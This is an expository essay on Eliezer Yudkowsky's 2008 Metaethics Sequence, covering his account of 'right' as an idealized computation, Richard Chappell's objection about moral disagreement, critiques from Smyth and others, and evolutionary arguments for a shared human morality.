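# Yudkowsky on moral disagreement and moral progress in the Metaethics Sequence

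## The posts and the view of morality behind them

The Metaethics Sequence is a series of blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published in the summer of 2008. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what makes moral claims true, if anything does. Yudkowsky argues that "right" refers to a computation, a very large procedure for judging situations that people use all the time but cannot write down. If morality is something human minds compute, it is not obvious how people can be mistaken about it, disagree about it or improve at it. Several of the posts address this difficulty.

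Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He recalls in *overcoming bias* that he wrote daily about human rationality from August 2007 to May 2009 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He later moved his posts to LessWrong, a community site that split off from Hanson's blog. He warns that the posts depend heavily on one another and suggests reading them in order.

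Five posts matter most for disagreement and progress. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, which argues from evolutionary biology that humans share the same mental machinery, appeared on 24 June 2008, according to LessWrong's later rerun of the post. *Whither Moral Progress?* followed on 16 July and put its question to readers without answering it. Yudkowsky set out his theory on 29 July in *The Meaning of Right*. He remarks there that he should have covered morality between people first, and he posted *Interpersonal Morality* about sixteen hours later to fill the gap. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, published on 10 August, replies to an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. According to *Metaethics*, LessWrong's overview of the subject, Yudkowsky later worried that the sequence had failed to convey its central point.

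### How "should" passes backward

Yudkowsky begins *The Meaning of Right* by suggesting that someone who is stuck on what rightness is can ask instead how a human brain comes to label things "right". This is a question in cognitive science and has no moral content. He thinks answering it may make the original question easier but does not settle it. He uses the way moral reasoning looks from the inside as evidence about what the brain is doing.

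Suppose a train is heading toward a child strapped to the tracks, and a switch will stop the train. It is right to flip the switch. If a string flips the switch, it is right to pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, it is right to press the button. Each action takes on the rightness of what it brings about, as long as it has no other important consequences. Yudkowsky thinks this holds for moralities of duty too, since anyone with an obligation to save the child has an obligation to press the button. Some people can imagine that a child's life has no value, but it is much harder to imagine a morality in which you should save the child but should do none of the things that would save it.

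Following the same chain from the button toward the child raises a series of "why" questions. You press the button to pull the string, pull the string to flip the switch, and flip the switch so that the child lives. If someone asks why the child should live, you can name a further consequence, such as that the child may grow up to be a great scientist, but they can then ask why that matters. Eventually the chain reaches a terminal value, which is something people value for its own sake. Pressing the button has only instrumental value because it matters only for what it leads to. People still argue about terminal values, and sometimes they change their minds.

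Yudkowsky then describes the same pattern in programming terms. A simple planning program has a model of its surroundings. It searches forward from the actions open to it and marks every situation it could reach. It also searches backward from the situations in which the child survives and marks whatever leads to them. Where the two sets meet, the program has a plan, which it carries out. The backward mark is a simple version of "should." A programmer could give it any name, or store it as a single bit, because its function depends entirely on the rule by which it spreads. On Yudkowsky's account, the human sense of "should" is how a far more complicated procedure of this type feels to the person running it.

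Humans also reason about rightness as they would about any other attribute. A hunter who was glad to have a waterskin on the last three hunts may conclude that taking one is a good idea in general, and so take one on the next hunt without planning it from scratch. But if "should" is a label inside a planner, people who call actions right may be mistaking a feature of their own minds for a feature of the world.

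### Computed properties

To answer the suspicion, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that looks at any group of objects and automatically perceives the remainder after dividing their number by 5. Since 17 is three fives and 2 left over, a group of 17 objects looks "remainder-2-ish", as a group of 2 or 7 does. The owner of this mind might not know how to divide, or even count. They would just have five words for five ways that groups can look.

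Such a person would be wrong to suppose that remainder is an additional physical attribute of the group, like an electric charge. But if they say that the red things on the table have remainder 2, their claim is definite, and you can check it by counting. Seventeen objects have remainder 2, and anyone who says 3 is mistaken. So a property can appear in true and false statements without having a physical existence of its own, but there must be a stable way to compute it, even if the person computing it can't say what that way is.

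The example removes one reason for thinking that moral claims cannot be true, but it gives no reason to think that morality resembles arithmetic in the respect that matters most for disagreement. Everyone who divides 17 by 5 runs the same computation. It is an empirical question whether everyone who asks what is right also runs the same computation.

### What the word stands for

For the little planning program, "right" can be explained without "good", "better", "moral", "should" or any other word of that family. It means "leads to the child living". For a human being, Yudkowsky says, the replacement would be enormous. It would include whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great many other things. No one can recite it, any more than they could list the neurons in their head.

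By *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky had concluded that the word "computation" was not getting his idea across, and he offered "idealized abstract dynamic" as a more comfortable name for the same thing. He called it "abstract" because the procedure is distinct from the state of any particular brain. "Idealized" refers to a clause in *The Meaning of Right* that is easy to miss but that the later posts depend on.

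In Yudkowsky's account, the computation includes both a person's present values and the moral arguments that would sway that person if they heard them. He can therefore regard his own present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments. He uses "extrapolation" to mean working out what someone would value if they knew the facts and had heard every argument that would move them.

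Without this clause, the theory could explain little about moral error. If "right" referred to whatever a person currently values, nobody could have the wrong terminal values, because there would be no other standard to judge them by. With the arguments included, what you believe to be right today can differ from what your own procedure would produce if you ran it further, and you may discover this when you hear a new argument.

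The standard for what counts as a good argument is also part of the computation. Yudkowsky considers someone who says that interracial marriage disgusts them and calls this a moral intuition. He replies that there is no general rule to obey intuitions. He would answer the disgust with an ordinary argument, such as that a marriage between consenting adults hurts no one. If the person changes their mind, one part of their morality has outweighed another, without any appeal to an authority outside human morality. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular in a sense, but he sees no alternative, because anyone who doubts their own moral judgment has to use that judgment to do so.

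He qualifies the clause with "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This matters because a person might end up with one set of values if they heard argument A before argument B and another if they heard B first, with no further argument that would bring the two outcomes together. There would then be no single ideal for this person's present values to approximate, and the theory would not settle the questions on which the outcomes differ. Yudkowsky does not show that human values are free of this problem. He says that two people in a quarrel might hold much closer views than they do now if they had all the facts and a million years to think, but adds that they might not.

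### One-place and two-place functions

The view described so far could be misread as the claim that "right" means "right according to whoever is judging". Yudkowsky rules out this reading with a distinction from programming, where a function is a rule that takes inputs and returns an output. "Sexy" can name a two-place function, which takes an admirer and an object of admiration, so its output changes with the admirer. It can also name a one-place function, which takes only the object and applies one particular sense of what is sexy. Yudkowsky thinks morality is a one-place function whose only input is a situation.

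Let J(p, s) be the verdict that person p would give on situation s, and let R(s) be the verdict of one fixed procedure on s. Suppose a pill makes you want to kill people. J(you after the pill, a killing) may well be "right", but R(a killing) is still "wrong", because R's verdict depends on facts about the situation, such as someone's death, and not on the state of your brain. Yudkowsky says that you might then kill, but something other than morality would be controlling your actions. He thinks people mean R when they say that killing would be wrong even if they came to think it right.

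The pill example is consistent with the clause about arguments, even though a pill and an argument can both change what a person wants. R already includes the arguments that would sway the person by the standards they hold, and a drug is not an argument. This distinction is easy to draw for a pill but harder for an upbringing.

When Yudkowsky says "right", he refers to the procedure R that his own brain uses, and when a reader says "right", the reader refers to the one in their own brain. He maintains that both uses of the word refer to the same thing. He uses this to answer the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that for any definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky thinks the question seems open only because nobody can see the whole definition. If you could write out both "that big function" and "right" in full, you would get the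 same enormous expression twice, and the question would reduce to whether A equals A.

That reply works only between people who share the computation. Yudkowsky expects a large overlap among humans because he holds that everyone without brain damage has the same complex mental machinery, a claim known as the psychological unity of humankind. He does not expect the overlap to extend to every possible mind. His standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined mind that wants only to fill the universe with as many paperclips as possible. No moral argument would move it. It is not mistaken about what is right, because it is not trying to work that out. Its actions are still wrong according to R. Philosophers who want morality to bind every rational being will find this account insufficient, and Yudkowsky tells them that he cannot restore that kind of morality.

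LessWrong describes the view as closest to the moral functionalism of the philosopher Frank Jackson, who holds that moral words refer to ordinary descriptive properties through the role those words play in people's shared moral thinking. The site also classes Yudkowsky as a cognitivist, someone who thinks that moral sentences are true or false, but not as a moral realist. Whether he counts as a realist depends on how strictly realism is defined. He holds that killing stays wrong whatever anyone comes to think of it, which sounds realist. But he also holds that it is wrong because of a procedure that evolution happened to build into one species, and many realists would not accept that as a sufficient basis for morality.

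### Why error, disagreement and progress matter

In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky calls disagreement, error and progress the "primary drivers" of his metaethics, and he specifies that he means those about terminal values. Mistakes about instrumental values give no theory much trouble, because a person who presses the wrong button after misreading the wiring has made an ordinary factual error. A person who seems to care about the wrong things is harder to account for, especially if "right" is tied to human minds. On the crudest version of such a view, "this is right" means "I approve of this". A speaker who knows their own feelings could then never be wrong, two people with opposite feelings would both be speaking the truth without contradicting each other, and a society that changed its morals would have become different but not better. Yudkowsky does not accept these results.

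Yudkowsky took this up for a practical reason. In *The Meaning of Right* he describes himself as a programmer of "Friendly AI", who had to get a physical system outside himself to do what is right. He thought the theory should change very little in everyday life and told readers to go back to their earlier moral arguments, but a programmer has to do more. If people never made moral errors and never disagreed, the programmer could record what they value today and build that into the machine. But a machine built that way in a slave-holding society would have gone on defending slavery, and nobody has shown that present opinions are free of equally bad mistakes. The programmer therefore has to aim at whatever those opinions approximate, which no one can write down. When two people disagree about abortion, the programmer also needs to know whether they are approximating the same thing.

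## How two people can disagree about right and wrong

In Richard Chappell's objection, Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell called the procedure that Bob's moral words refer to morality_Bob. On Yudkowsky's account, Chappell argued, Bob's sentence is true exactly when morality_Bob forbids abortion. If it does, Bob has spoken truly, and Sally has not denied anything he said, because her words refer to her own procedure. But Bob and Sally plainly do disagree, so Chappell concluded that whatever Yudkowsky was analysing, "it is not morality".

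Yudkowsky begins his reply in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* by saying that two people can disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and it is possible to be wrong about it. He thought Chappell had ruled out error at the start by supposing that there is "no disputing" what morality_Bob forbids, so he discusses error before the shared subject.

### How Bob can be wrong about his own morality

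Yudkowsky guessed that Chappell pictured morality_Bob as a fixed list of the opinions Bob would state if asked. Bob could hardly be mistaken about an item on that list, such as "Abortion is wrong." Yudkowsky had in mind a specification that generates opinions as it is worked out. He compares it to a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that writes symbols on a tape by following fixed rules. One such machine, with six internal states and two symbols, has only twelve rules, yet it writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops. Someone who knew all twelve rules could still be badly wrong about the number of ones, and Bob is in a worse position because he can't read his own rules.

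The simplest way a person can be wrong about morality is to be mistaken about ordinary facts. If Bob opposes abortion because he thinks fetuses are aware of the outside world, learning that they aren't might change his mind about abortion. This would change his instrumental values, but not what he values for its own sake.

Bob may also have decided what counts as a person while he was confused about what consciousness is. Yudkowsky suggests that if Bob had fully understood consciousness, he would not have been tempted to define personhood by "the beginning of life" or "the human kind". Bob would then state a different general rule about which physical things are ends in themselves, so his professed terminal values would change. Yudkowsky treats this as an example of a wider problem. A valid moral argument can be hard to find, and someone who has never come across it may keep stating a general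 rule that it would have led them to give up.

Bob's upbringing is a less obvious source of error. He grew up Christian and now regards that as an illegitimate influence on his thinking. But when he weighs the arguments about abortion, his upbringing still sways his conclusion without his noticing. He believes his answer follows from his considered beliefs, but it is left over from childhood. Yudkowsky notes that he and Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to trust what Bob says about his own morals in such a case.

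Finally, Bob may believe that God's word determines what is right and that God has forbidden abortion in the Bible. Yudkowsky counts this as a mistake about metaethics, and it does more damage than a mistake about fetuses because it affects every subject on which Bob consults scripture. It leads him to adopt moral rules he would not adopt if he knew enough about the universe to lose his belief about where morality comes from.

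Yudkowsky does not say which values would change if Bob corrected the errors about his upbringing and about God. Both errors can distort the terminal values Bob states, because rules from scripture can concern ends as well as means, and a hidden influence from his upbringing can alter how much weight he gives to an end. Correcting the errors changes Bob's beliefs about morality_Bob, which itself stays the same.

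In *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a later LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter asked why morality_Bob has the suffix "_Bob" if it is an idealized procedure that Bob may not know. Yudkowsky uses the suffix because he picks out the procedure through the speaker's brain. This leaves half of Chappell's objection unanswered. Bob can be wrong about morality_Bob, but Sally so far has no reason to talk about it.

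### What Bob and Sally are arguing about

Yudkowsky thinks it would be unrealistic to read Sally as saying that morality_Bob allows abortion. Instead, he writes a conversation in which she and Bob are far more articulate about metaethics than anyone in a real quarrel. Sally asks Bob whether he thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong, and he does. She thinks abortion is right, and she doesn't think this is because she is a psychopath. She says most people would agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and heard the arguments she has heard.

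Bob concludes that they have a moral disagreement because each believes they share a moral frame of reference, meaning that their moral words refer to the same procedure. Sally replies that they could be wrong, since neither of them can inspect that procedure. Bob answers that the two meanings need only agree "up to the third decimal place", or be similar enough that they ought to give similar answers about abortion. Sally agrees to assume they are asking the same question until someone proves otherwise. They can then say "wrong" and "right" without qualification, and at least one of them must be mistaken.

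Finally, Bob adds that their procedures might differ on abortion in a way that no argument could resolve. In that case, he says, "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong."

If each procedure gives a definite verdict on abortion, there are four possible situations:

| morality_Bob | morality_Sally | Bob: "It is wrong" | Sally: "It is right" | Do they contradict each other? |
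|---|---|---|---|---|
| forbids | forbids | true | false | yes |
| allows | allows | false | true | yes |
| forbids | allows | true | true | no |
| allows | forbids | false | false | no |

Yudkowsky does not discuss the bottom row, but it follows from his assumptions. In that row, each speaker has misjudged their own morality, but the two aren't contradicting each other. An argument between Bob and Sally could sound the same in all four situations. They can't confirm that they share a frame of reference on abortion by comparing the two verdicts, because they are still trying to work those verdicts out. Their confidence that they share one has to come from elsewhere, such as general evidence that human minds are alike. Since Bob asks only for a match on the issue at hand, two people could share a frame of reference on theft but not on abortion.

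Yudkowsky contrasts Bob and Sally with a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer. The two machines act differently, but he says they are not disagreeing about anything. They would need a shared meaning of "should" to disagree about which goal *should* direct their actions, but each machine's only standard is its own goal.

Yudkowsky thinks it would be extreme to say that another human being does not share your moral frame of reference, and he illustrates this with a psychopath who is offered a pill that would make him care about other people. If the psychopath would choose to take it once fully informed, the two of you still share a moral frame of reference. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that his own ability to care was neurologically damaged, and he allows that some psychopaths might refuse. The reason for taking the pill must matter too, since someone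 might swallow it only to stay out of prison. The test also depends on what a person would choose if fully informed, which nobody can observe directly, so it is better for explaining what a shared frame of reference is than for finding out whether two people have one.

### Disagreement that no argument would end

Yudkowsky agreed with Chappell that moral disagreement exists, but objected to Chappell's using it as an unquestionable premise. He thought a theory has to explain why people seem to disagree, and that the explanation might show that they sometimes don't.

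Chappell returned to the subject in a 2011 LessWrong discussion. In his summary, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z" because those are what the speaker values after suitable idealization. On this theory, if Chappell had a serial killer's values, murder would still be wrong, but he would speak a slightly different language in which the sentence "Murder is right" was true. Chappell thought this improved on the simple view that moral claims report the speaker's attitudes, but he still had objections.

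One of Chappell's objections was that two people can disagree even if nothing could ever bring them to agree. He imagined Bob and Jane, whose opposing views on abortion would not change whatever they learned. On Yudkowsky's theory they are talking past each other, like one person who says "I am tall" and another who replies "No, I am not tall." Chappell found this implausible. He thought that people who make moral judgments are trying to match a standard outside themselves, and that two people can aim at that standard while differing completely about what it requires.

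Other commenters replied that Chappell had ignored the computation needed to work out what follows from one's values. People haven't done all of it, so they can be wrong about what their values imply and can argue about it. Chappell answered that this made room for more error without changing the structure of the theory, and that under it, two people who had worked out every consequence of their values and still differed would have nothing left to disagree about. lessdazed replied that this begged the question, because the fact that intelligent people disagree about morality doesn't show that people who know every logical consequence of their beliefs could disagree too. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky allows two agents to disagree fundamentally about values. Chappell answered that this covers people wanting different things, but not their making conflicting moral judgments at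 the deepest level. Someone else asked how a disagreement that can't be resolved even in principle differs from talking past each other.

Chappell also objected that the theory makes people infallible in one respect. Under the theory, Bob can be wrong about what his deepest values are, but he can know in advance that they are right, because they fix what "right" means when he says it. One commenter replied that this only means knowing that you run some computation or other. Chappell agreed that people know that much, but he said they do not ordinarily know that their fundamental values are right, so the theory gets the concept wrong. Another commenter had doubts about objective morality but still wondered whether even fully extrapolated values would be on the right track.

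This infallibility doesn't help Bob much in an argument, since it doesn't support any particular opinion he holds. But it does rule out the seemingly sensible worry that a person's values could be mistaken even after the person had corrected every error by their own standards.

Chappell's own view has a drawback too. In the comments under the 2008 post, he took reasonableness as a basic notion that no one can analyse further and suggested that it brings certain moral norms with it. A commenter named Carl objected that a superintelligent pencil maximizer with a superhuman grasp of human ethics would then count as unreasonable only because Chappell had fitted the notion to himself, his culture or his species. Chappell replied that explanation has to stop somewhere. He argued that we already call a mind unreasonable if it expects the future to be unlike the past, even if it updates its beliefs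 flawlessly from that starting point. For Yudkowsky, explanation stops at the procedure in human brains. Chappell said in 2011 that anyone who rejects an external standard should conclude that morality doesn't exist. He compared saying that morality exists "as a computation" to saying that the tooth fairy exists as one's mother.

Academic philosophers had argued over a similar problem since the early 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment devised by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. They were arguing against Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates how people use it. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "right" much as we do. They deliberate with it and generally feel moved to do what they call right. But suppose our use of the word tracks whatever maximizes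 happiness, while theirs tracks certain duties. Boyd's theory then implies that the two words refer to different properties, and that we would not contradict the Twin Earthers when we argued with them about what is right. Horgan and Timmons thought it more plausible that the moral disagreement would be real, because the word plays the same role in both communities.

The same difficulty arises for Yudkowsky if the Twin Earthers run a different procedure from ours. It is much harder to accept that they have no moral disagreement with us, since they use moral words to work out what to do. A paperclip maximizer doesn't use moral words that way, so it is easy to accept that it has no moral disagreement with anyone.

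Some philosophers answer that the two communities are really arguing about which property "right" *should* refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same problem may then arise for that "should". Yudkowsky made much the same point about his two machines, so he cannot give this answer. He could say that the communities feel opposed because they have conflicting wishes about what to do. That seems true, but it explains their quarrel without using his account of what moral words mean.

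One can also accept that such communities do not disagree. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, counts this as an advantage. If n communities all contradict one another and yours has no special evidence in its favour, your chance of being right is at best 1 in n. If the communities use different concepts, they don't contradict one another and this problem doesn't arise. Dogramaci also doesn't find it obvious that they would disagree, and doubts that we can simply tell whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about cutting out the heart of a human sacrifice. Yudkowsky can likewise say that paperclip maximizers don't contradict him, so their existence gives him no reason to doubt his own morality. He can't say the same about Bob and Sally without giving up his advice to treat other people as partners in an argument.

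### Whether mistaken facts explain moral disputes

Yudkowsky's reply to Chappell therefore works best if most human disputes come from errors in working out a shared morality. The most familiar such error is a mistake about ordinary facts. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual ignorance almost never explains the moral disputes that matter most. The paper is mainly about moral realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes and have to explain why whole societies missed them. But Smyth extends the criticism to relativists who judge people by the beliefs they would hold without their factual errors. Yudkowsky's extrapolation also involves correcting factual errors, so the criticism bears on him too.

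Both sides of the abortion debate agree that killing a person is seriously wrong, but Smyth argues that there is no neutral definition of "person" that could settle their dispute, because people usually apply the word according to moral views they already hold. People often use the word "human" in the same way. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, doubted whether a Jew could be "really human" because Jews denied that Jesus was the son of God. He was addressing Jews directly, so he can't have thought that they lacked ordinary human intelligence.

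Bob might learn from a complete theory of consciousness exactly when a fetus begins to feel anything, but he would not learn that feeling makes something a person. He would need a further moral premise for that, and Sally's opponents may reject it. Yudkowsky partly avoids this objection because he says that correcting Bob's confusion about personhood changes Bob's stated terminal values, and he never presents the correction as purely factual. But he must assume that morality_Bob already contains a standard that would lead Bob from the facts about consciousness to the new rule. Otherwise, Bob could understand consciousness perfectly and still define personhood as he did before.

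Smyth also argues that the facts people cite are often not the reason they hold a moral view. Someone who says cockroaches are awful and deserve extermination may add that they spread disease. If you proved that they didn't, the person would probably still want them dead, because the belief came from disgust and the point about disease came later. Smyth thinks views on the death penalty are similar. People argue about whether it deters crime, but few would switch sides if they lost that argument. Smyth cites research suggesting that retributive emotions play a large part in support for executions.

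To illustrate how much this could matter, Smyth supposes that 75% of moral beliefs rest on gut feeling and 25% on factual beliefs. If you pick two beliefs independently, there is about a 56% chance that both rest on gut feeling (0.75 × 0.75) and about a 6% chance that both rest on factual beliefs (0.25 × 0.25). Smyth concludes that factual ignorance can definitively explain away only that 6% of disagreements, but accepts that it also explains some of the remaining 38% or so, which are mixed pairs. On these assumptions, factual ignorance can explain between 6% and 44% of disagreements.

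The 75% figure is an illustrative assumption, and the two sides of a real dispute are unlikely to be independent, because some topics provoke gut feeling in nearly everyone. In the extreme case, where the topic alone determines whether people rely on gut feeling or facts, both sides would rely on gut feeling in 75% of disputes and on facts in 25%. Smyth also expects people's most important moral beliefs to depend on feeling more than their other moral beliefs do. If 90% of those important beliefs rested on gut feeling and the two sides were independent, both would rely on facts only 1% of the time. The calculation is better read as a reason not to assume that information will end a dispute than as an estimate of how often it will.

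The criticism applies to some of Bob's errors more than others. His mistake about fetuses matters only if it is why he opposes abortion, and the same is true of his belief in God's command. If Bob lost his faith and still thought abortion was wrong, but could give no other reason, scripture was probably not the source of his view.

The influence of Bob's upbringing holds up better. Smyth relies on psychological work suggesting that people often don't know why they hold their moral beliefs, and Bob doesn't notice his childhood affecting his. Smyth also notes that conscious reasoning can have more effect once people become aware of such influences. It is hard to know where to stop discounting them, because Sally's views and the egalitarian views of most modern readers also have a social history. Yudkowsky's case is narrower than a general suspicion of culture, since Bob himself rejects this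 influence. But Bob's sense of which influences to reject also has a history, which may be why it matters how far to trust his judgment.

Arguments that Bob has never heard could also still change his view in principle, since they can change values without correcting any fact, but it is uncertain how often they would. If people keep their moral views after losing every reason they gave for them, new arguments may not move them much either. A realist could call such people unreasonable. Yudkowsky can do so less easily, because his standard includes only the arguments that would move the person in question. If no argument or correction would change Bob's view, then morality_Bob really does forbid abortion. If none would change Sally's opposing view either, they are in the third row of the table.

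Smyth holds that disagreement among real people is no evidence either way about whether ideally informed people would disagree. If so, the long history of moral conflict doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, but Yudkowsky needs some other reason to think that Bob and Sally share a morality. He looks for one in evolutionary biology.

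## Why humans are expected to share a morality

### How complex adaptations spread

A complex adaptation is an evolved trait that needs many genes working together, such as a wing. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky argues that all members of a sexually reproducing species must have the same complex adaptations. Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that also has gene A. The other genes in the population are part of B's environment, so while A is rare, most carriers of B get no benefit from it. Natural selection therefore hardly favours B until A is nearly universal.

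The more genes a trait needs, the less likely one individual is to have them all. If a trait needs six genes and each is independently present in 10% of the population, the chance of having all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The genes would almost never produce their benefit, so they wouldn't become more common. A complex adaptation therefore has to evolve one gene at a time. By the time dozens of genes support it, everyone has some version of it, except individuals in whom a mutation has broken it. The older genes also become hard to change, because a new version of an older gene might work better on its own but disrupt the genes that depend on it.

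Individuals still differ, but only in small ways. One bird may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky supposes that Einstein might have had a dozen genetic variants that happened to work well together, and that each of his children would have inherited about half of them. Brains are complex adaptations too, so he thinks all humans without brain damage have the same emotions and basic ways of thinking.

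Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes. A single gene could act as a switch between two complex designs, but normally the better design would replace the other and the switch would disappear. Males and females both persist because neither can replace the other. Men and women can therefore differ emotionally where selection has pushed them in opposite directions. Where it hasn't, selection on one sex also changes the other, which is why men have nipples.

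As evidence, Yudkowsky cites Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that anthropologists no longer bother to report them. People in every known culture tell stories, make promises and become sexually jealous. They also show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions, although there is no obvious reason for a smile to have the shape it has. The list is better evidence for shared emotions than for shared moral views, because it includes making promises but not when people think it is acceptable to break one.

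### Differences the argument allows

A commenter on the post objected that B can spread before A is nearly universal. If 20% of the population has A, and B does no harm without it, B's average advantage is a fifth of what it would be if everyone had A. A 5% advantage would average 1%, which is still enough for B to spread. But the average shrinks quickly as more genes are involved. If B needed five partners, each at 20%, its 5% advantage would average only 0.0016%. The objection is strong for pairs of genes but much weaker for the complex machinery Yudkowsky had in mind.

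Frequency-dependent selection is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. Some gene variants help their carriers only while they are rare, so they persist without taking over. One commenter suspected that several human personality types coexist in this way. Others replied that the familiar examples, such as blood types, involve single genes and so belong to the froth. But a single gene can be a switch, and frequency-dependent selection answers Yudkowsky's question of why both versions of a switch would persist, without requiring two sexes. Another commenter mentioned the cuttlefish *Sepia apama*, in which some males disguise themselves as females. Every member of such a species could carry the genes for both designs, much as a man carries genes for building a uterus, without all of them developing the same behaviour. Nobody in the discussion showed that human moral differences arise this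 way, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule it out.

People can also have the same machinery at different strengths. One commenter used the example of pity. If pity is a complex adaptation, nearly everyone can feel it, but we can't infer from this how much pity a particular person will feel. Two people with all the same emotions could still disagree about what to do if they weigh pity against loyalty differently.

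*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) presents a case for differences of this kind between populations, summarising *The 10,000 Year Explosion* by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. They accept that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years, but argue that minor changes can spread quickly and have large effects. Dogs split from wolves about 15,000 years ago, and male wolves put a lot of effort into raising their pups while male dogs generally don't. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes in only forty years. Species can also lose adaptations quickly. Fish in dark caves, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years.

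Cochran and Harpending conclude that human populations probably have slightly different minds. Their animal examples are weak evidence for this, since breeders chose which foxes would reproduce and nobody has done that to humans. Their suggestions about human temperament, such as that life under rulers selected for submissiveness, are guesses about what selection might have favoured. But dogs show that an animal can come to care much less about its young without evolving any new machinery.

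Geneticists can now track recent human evolution directly in DNA from old skeletons. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for gene variants that had risen or fallen in frequency more consistently than migration and chance could explain, and found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. The median advantage or disadvantage at these places was 0.86% per generation.

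Akbari and colleagues also found shifts in large groups of genetic variants that predict psychological traits today. Over ten thousand years, the average genetic score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by the same amount. These scores, none of which measures a moral trait, come from research on people in industrial societies, and the variants may have had other effects in the past. Many variants linked to test performance are also linked to lower body fat, for example, so it is unclear what selection was favouring.

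These results fit Yudkowsky's picture of froth over a still pool, but the froth moves faster than his post might suggest. The schizophrenia trend comes from so many tiny effects that it disappears only when researchers exclude 825 places in the genome. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* describes a similar contrast in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. A genetic score for general cognition rose over about 20,000 years, while a score linked specifically to language stayed the same.

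Selection has often acted on different populations in similar ways. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 strong signals of selection, many of which seemed shared between regions. They had much less power to detect selection outside Europe, and the signals they could interpret mostly concerned diet, skin colour and immunity. Genetic research therefore gives little reason to think that different populations have different moral machinery, but it hasn't shown that the machinery has the same settings everywhere.

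### From shared machinery to shared conclusions

Even identical machinery might not be enough for a shared morality. Z. M. Davis, an early commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, guessed that Yudkowsky would argue for a more or less objective human morality. Davis objected that whatever all humans have in common can't settle their disputes. He argued that no one's moral stance can be contrary to human nature, because then no human could hold it. Yudkowsky replied that the post wasn't meant for that purpose. About a month later, in *The Meaning of Right*, he wrote that "the obvious reason for hope" that people's moralities overlap was psychological unity, along with the intuitions about symmetry and simplicity that people use in moral arguments.

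Yudkowsky can answer part of Davis's objection, because people who share a procedure can still be wrong about what it implies. But he still has to show that the procedure gives everyone the same answers despite their very different upbringings. A commenter on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* imagined two identical machines that make as many copies as possible of whatever object they are first given. If one is given a paperclip and the other a pencil, they end up with different goals despite having the same design. If experience sets some of our terminal values in a similar way, and later arguments can't change them, then two people with the same mental machinery could have different moralities.

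The biological argument applies only to genes. When a reader asked whether it also held for ideas, Yudkowsky said that it didn't, since people can change many parts of an idea or an invention at once. A culture can therefore develop a complicated moral code that its neighbours lack. Yudkowsky still expected that if humans fell into groups with different values for how everyone should behave, the groups would be divided by age, sex or brain damage, and "not 'Muslims vs. Christians!'" Another commenter took him to mean the values people would have after extrapolation, and expected cultural differences to fade once people learned about the other cultures they could have grown up in. This assumes that learning about another culture can undo the effects of growing up in one's own.

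A commenter named Roko thought that humans share evolved reactions of attraction and disgust, but that these cover only the situations our ancestors faced. On this view, abortion is a new problem that people have to compare with an old one. Someone who compares it with helping a member of the tribe will accept it, and someone who compares it with killing a baby won't. Yudkowsky asked why people with the same reactions would still choose different comparisons if they knew everything about the developing fetus. He added that quite a few hunter-gatherer tribes use infanticide as birth control. This weakens Roko's example, but it also suggests that people with the same evolved reactions can reach very different conclusions about infanticide.

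Yudkowsky limits his claim that humans share a morality to the values they would enforce on others. This leaves out a taste for pepperoni pizza and, in his own case, sexual orientation. He discusses the values people would enforce in *Interpersonal Morality*.

### Dennis and the pie

In an example of Yudkowsky's, five people find a pie, and one of them, Dennis, says it is fair for him to have all of it. No argument will change his mind. Yudkowsky says fairness doesn't depend on everyone agreeing to it, so the right thing to do is still to give Dennis a fifth, and the other four may use force if he tries to take more.

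He had used a milder version in *The Bedrock of Fairness* (2008), a dialogue in which three people find a pie and one of them, Zaire, wants half. Readers complicated the case by supposing that Zaire was starving, or that only a whole pie would cure someone who had been poisoned. One pointed out that nobody thinks it fair to give everyone on Earth the same amount of insulin. Another imagined a tribe that divides things according to a ranking of fitness, whose lowest members find this as natural as we find equal shares. Yudkowsky later wrote that the idea of a third each is bound to occur to any three humans dividing a pie. Even if so, the members of this tribe could think of equal shares and reject them as unfair.

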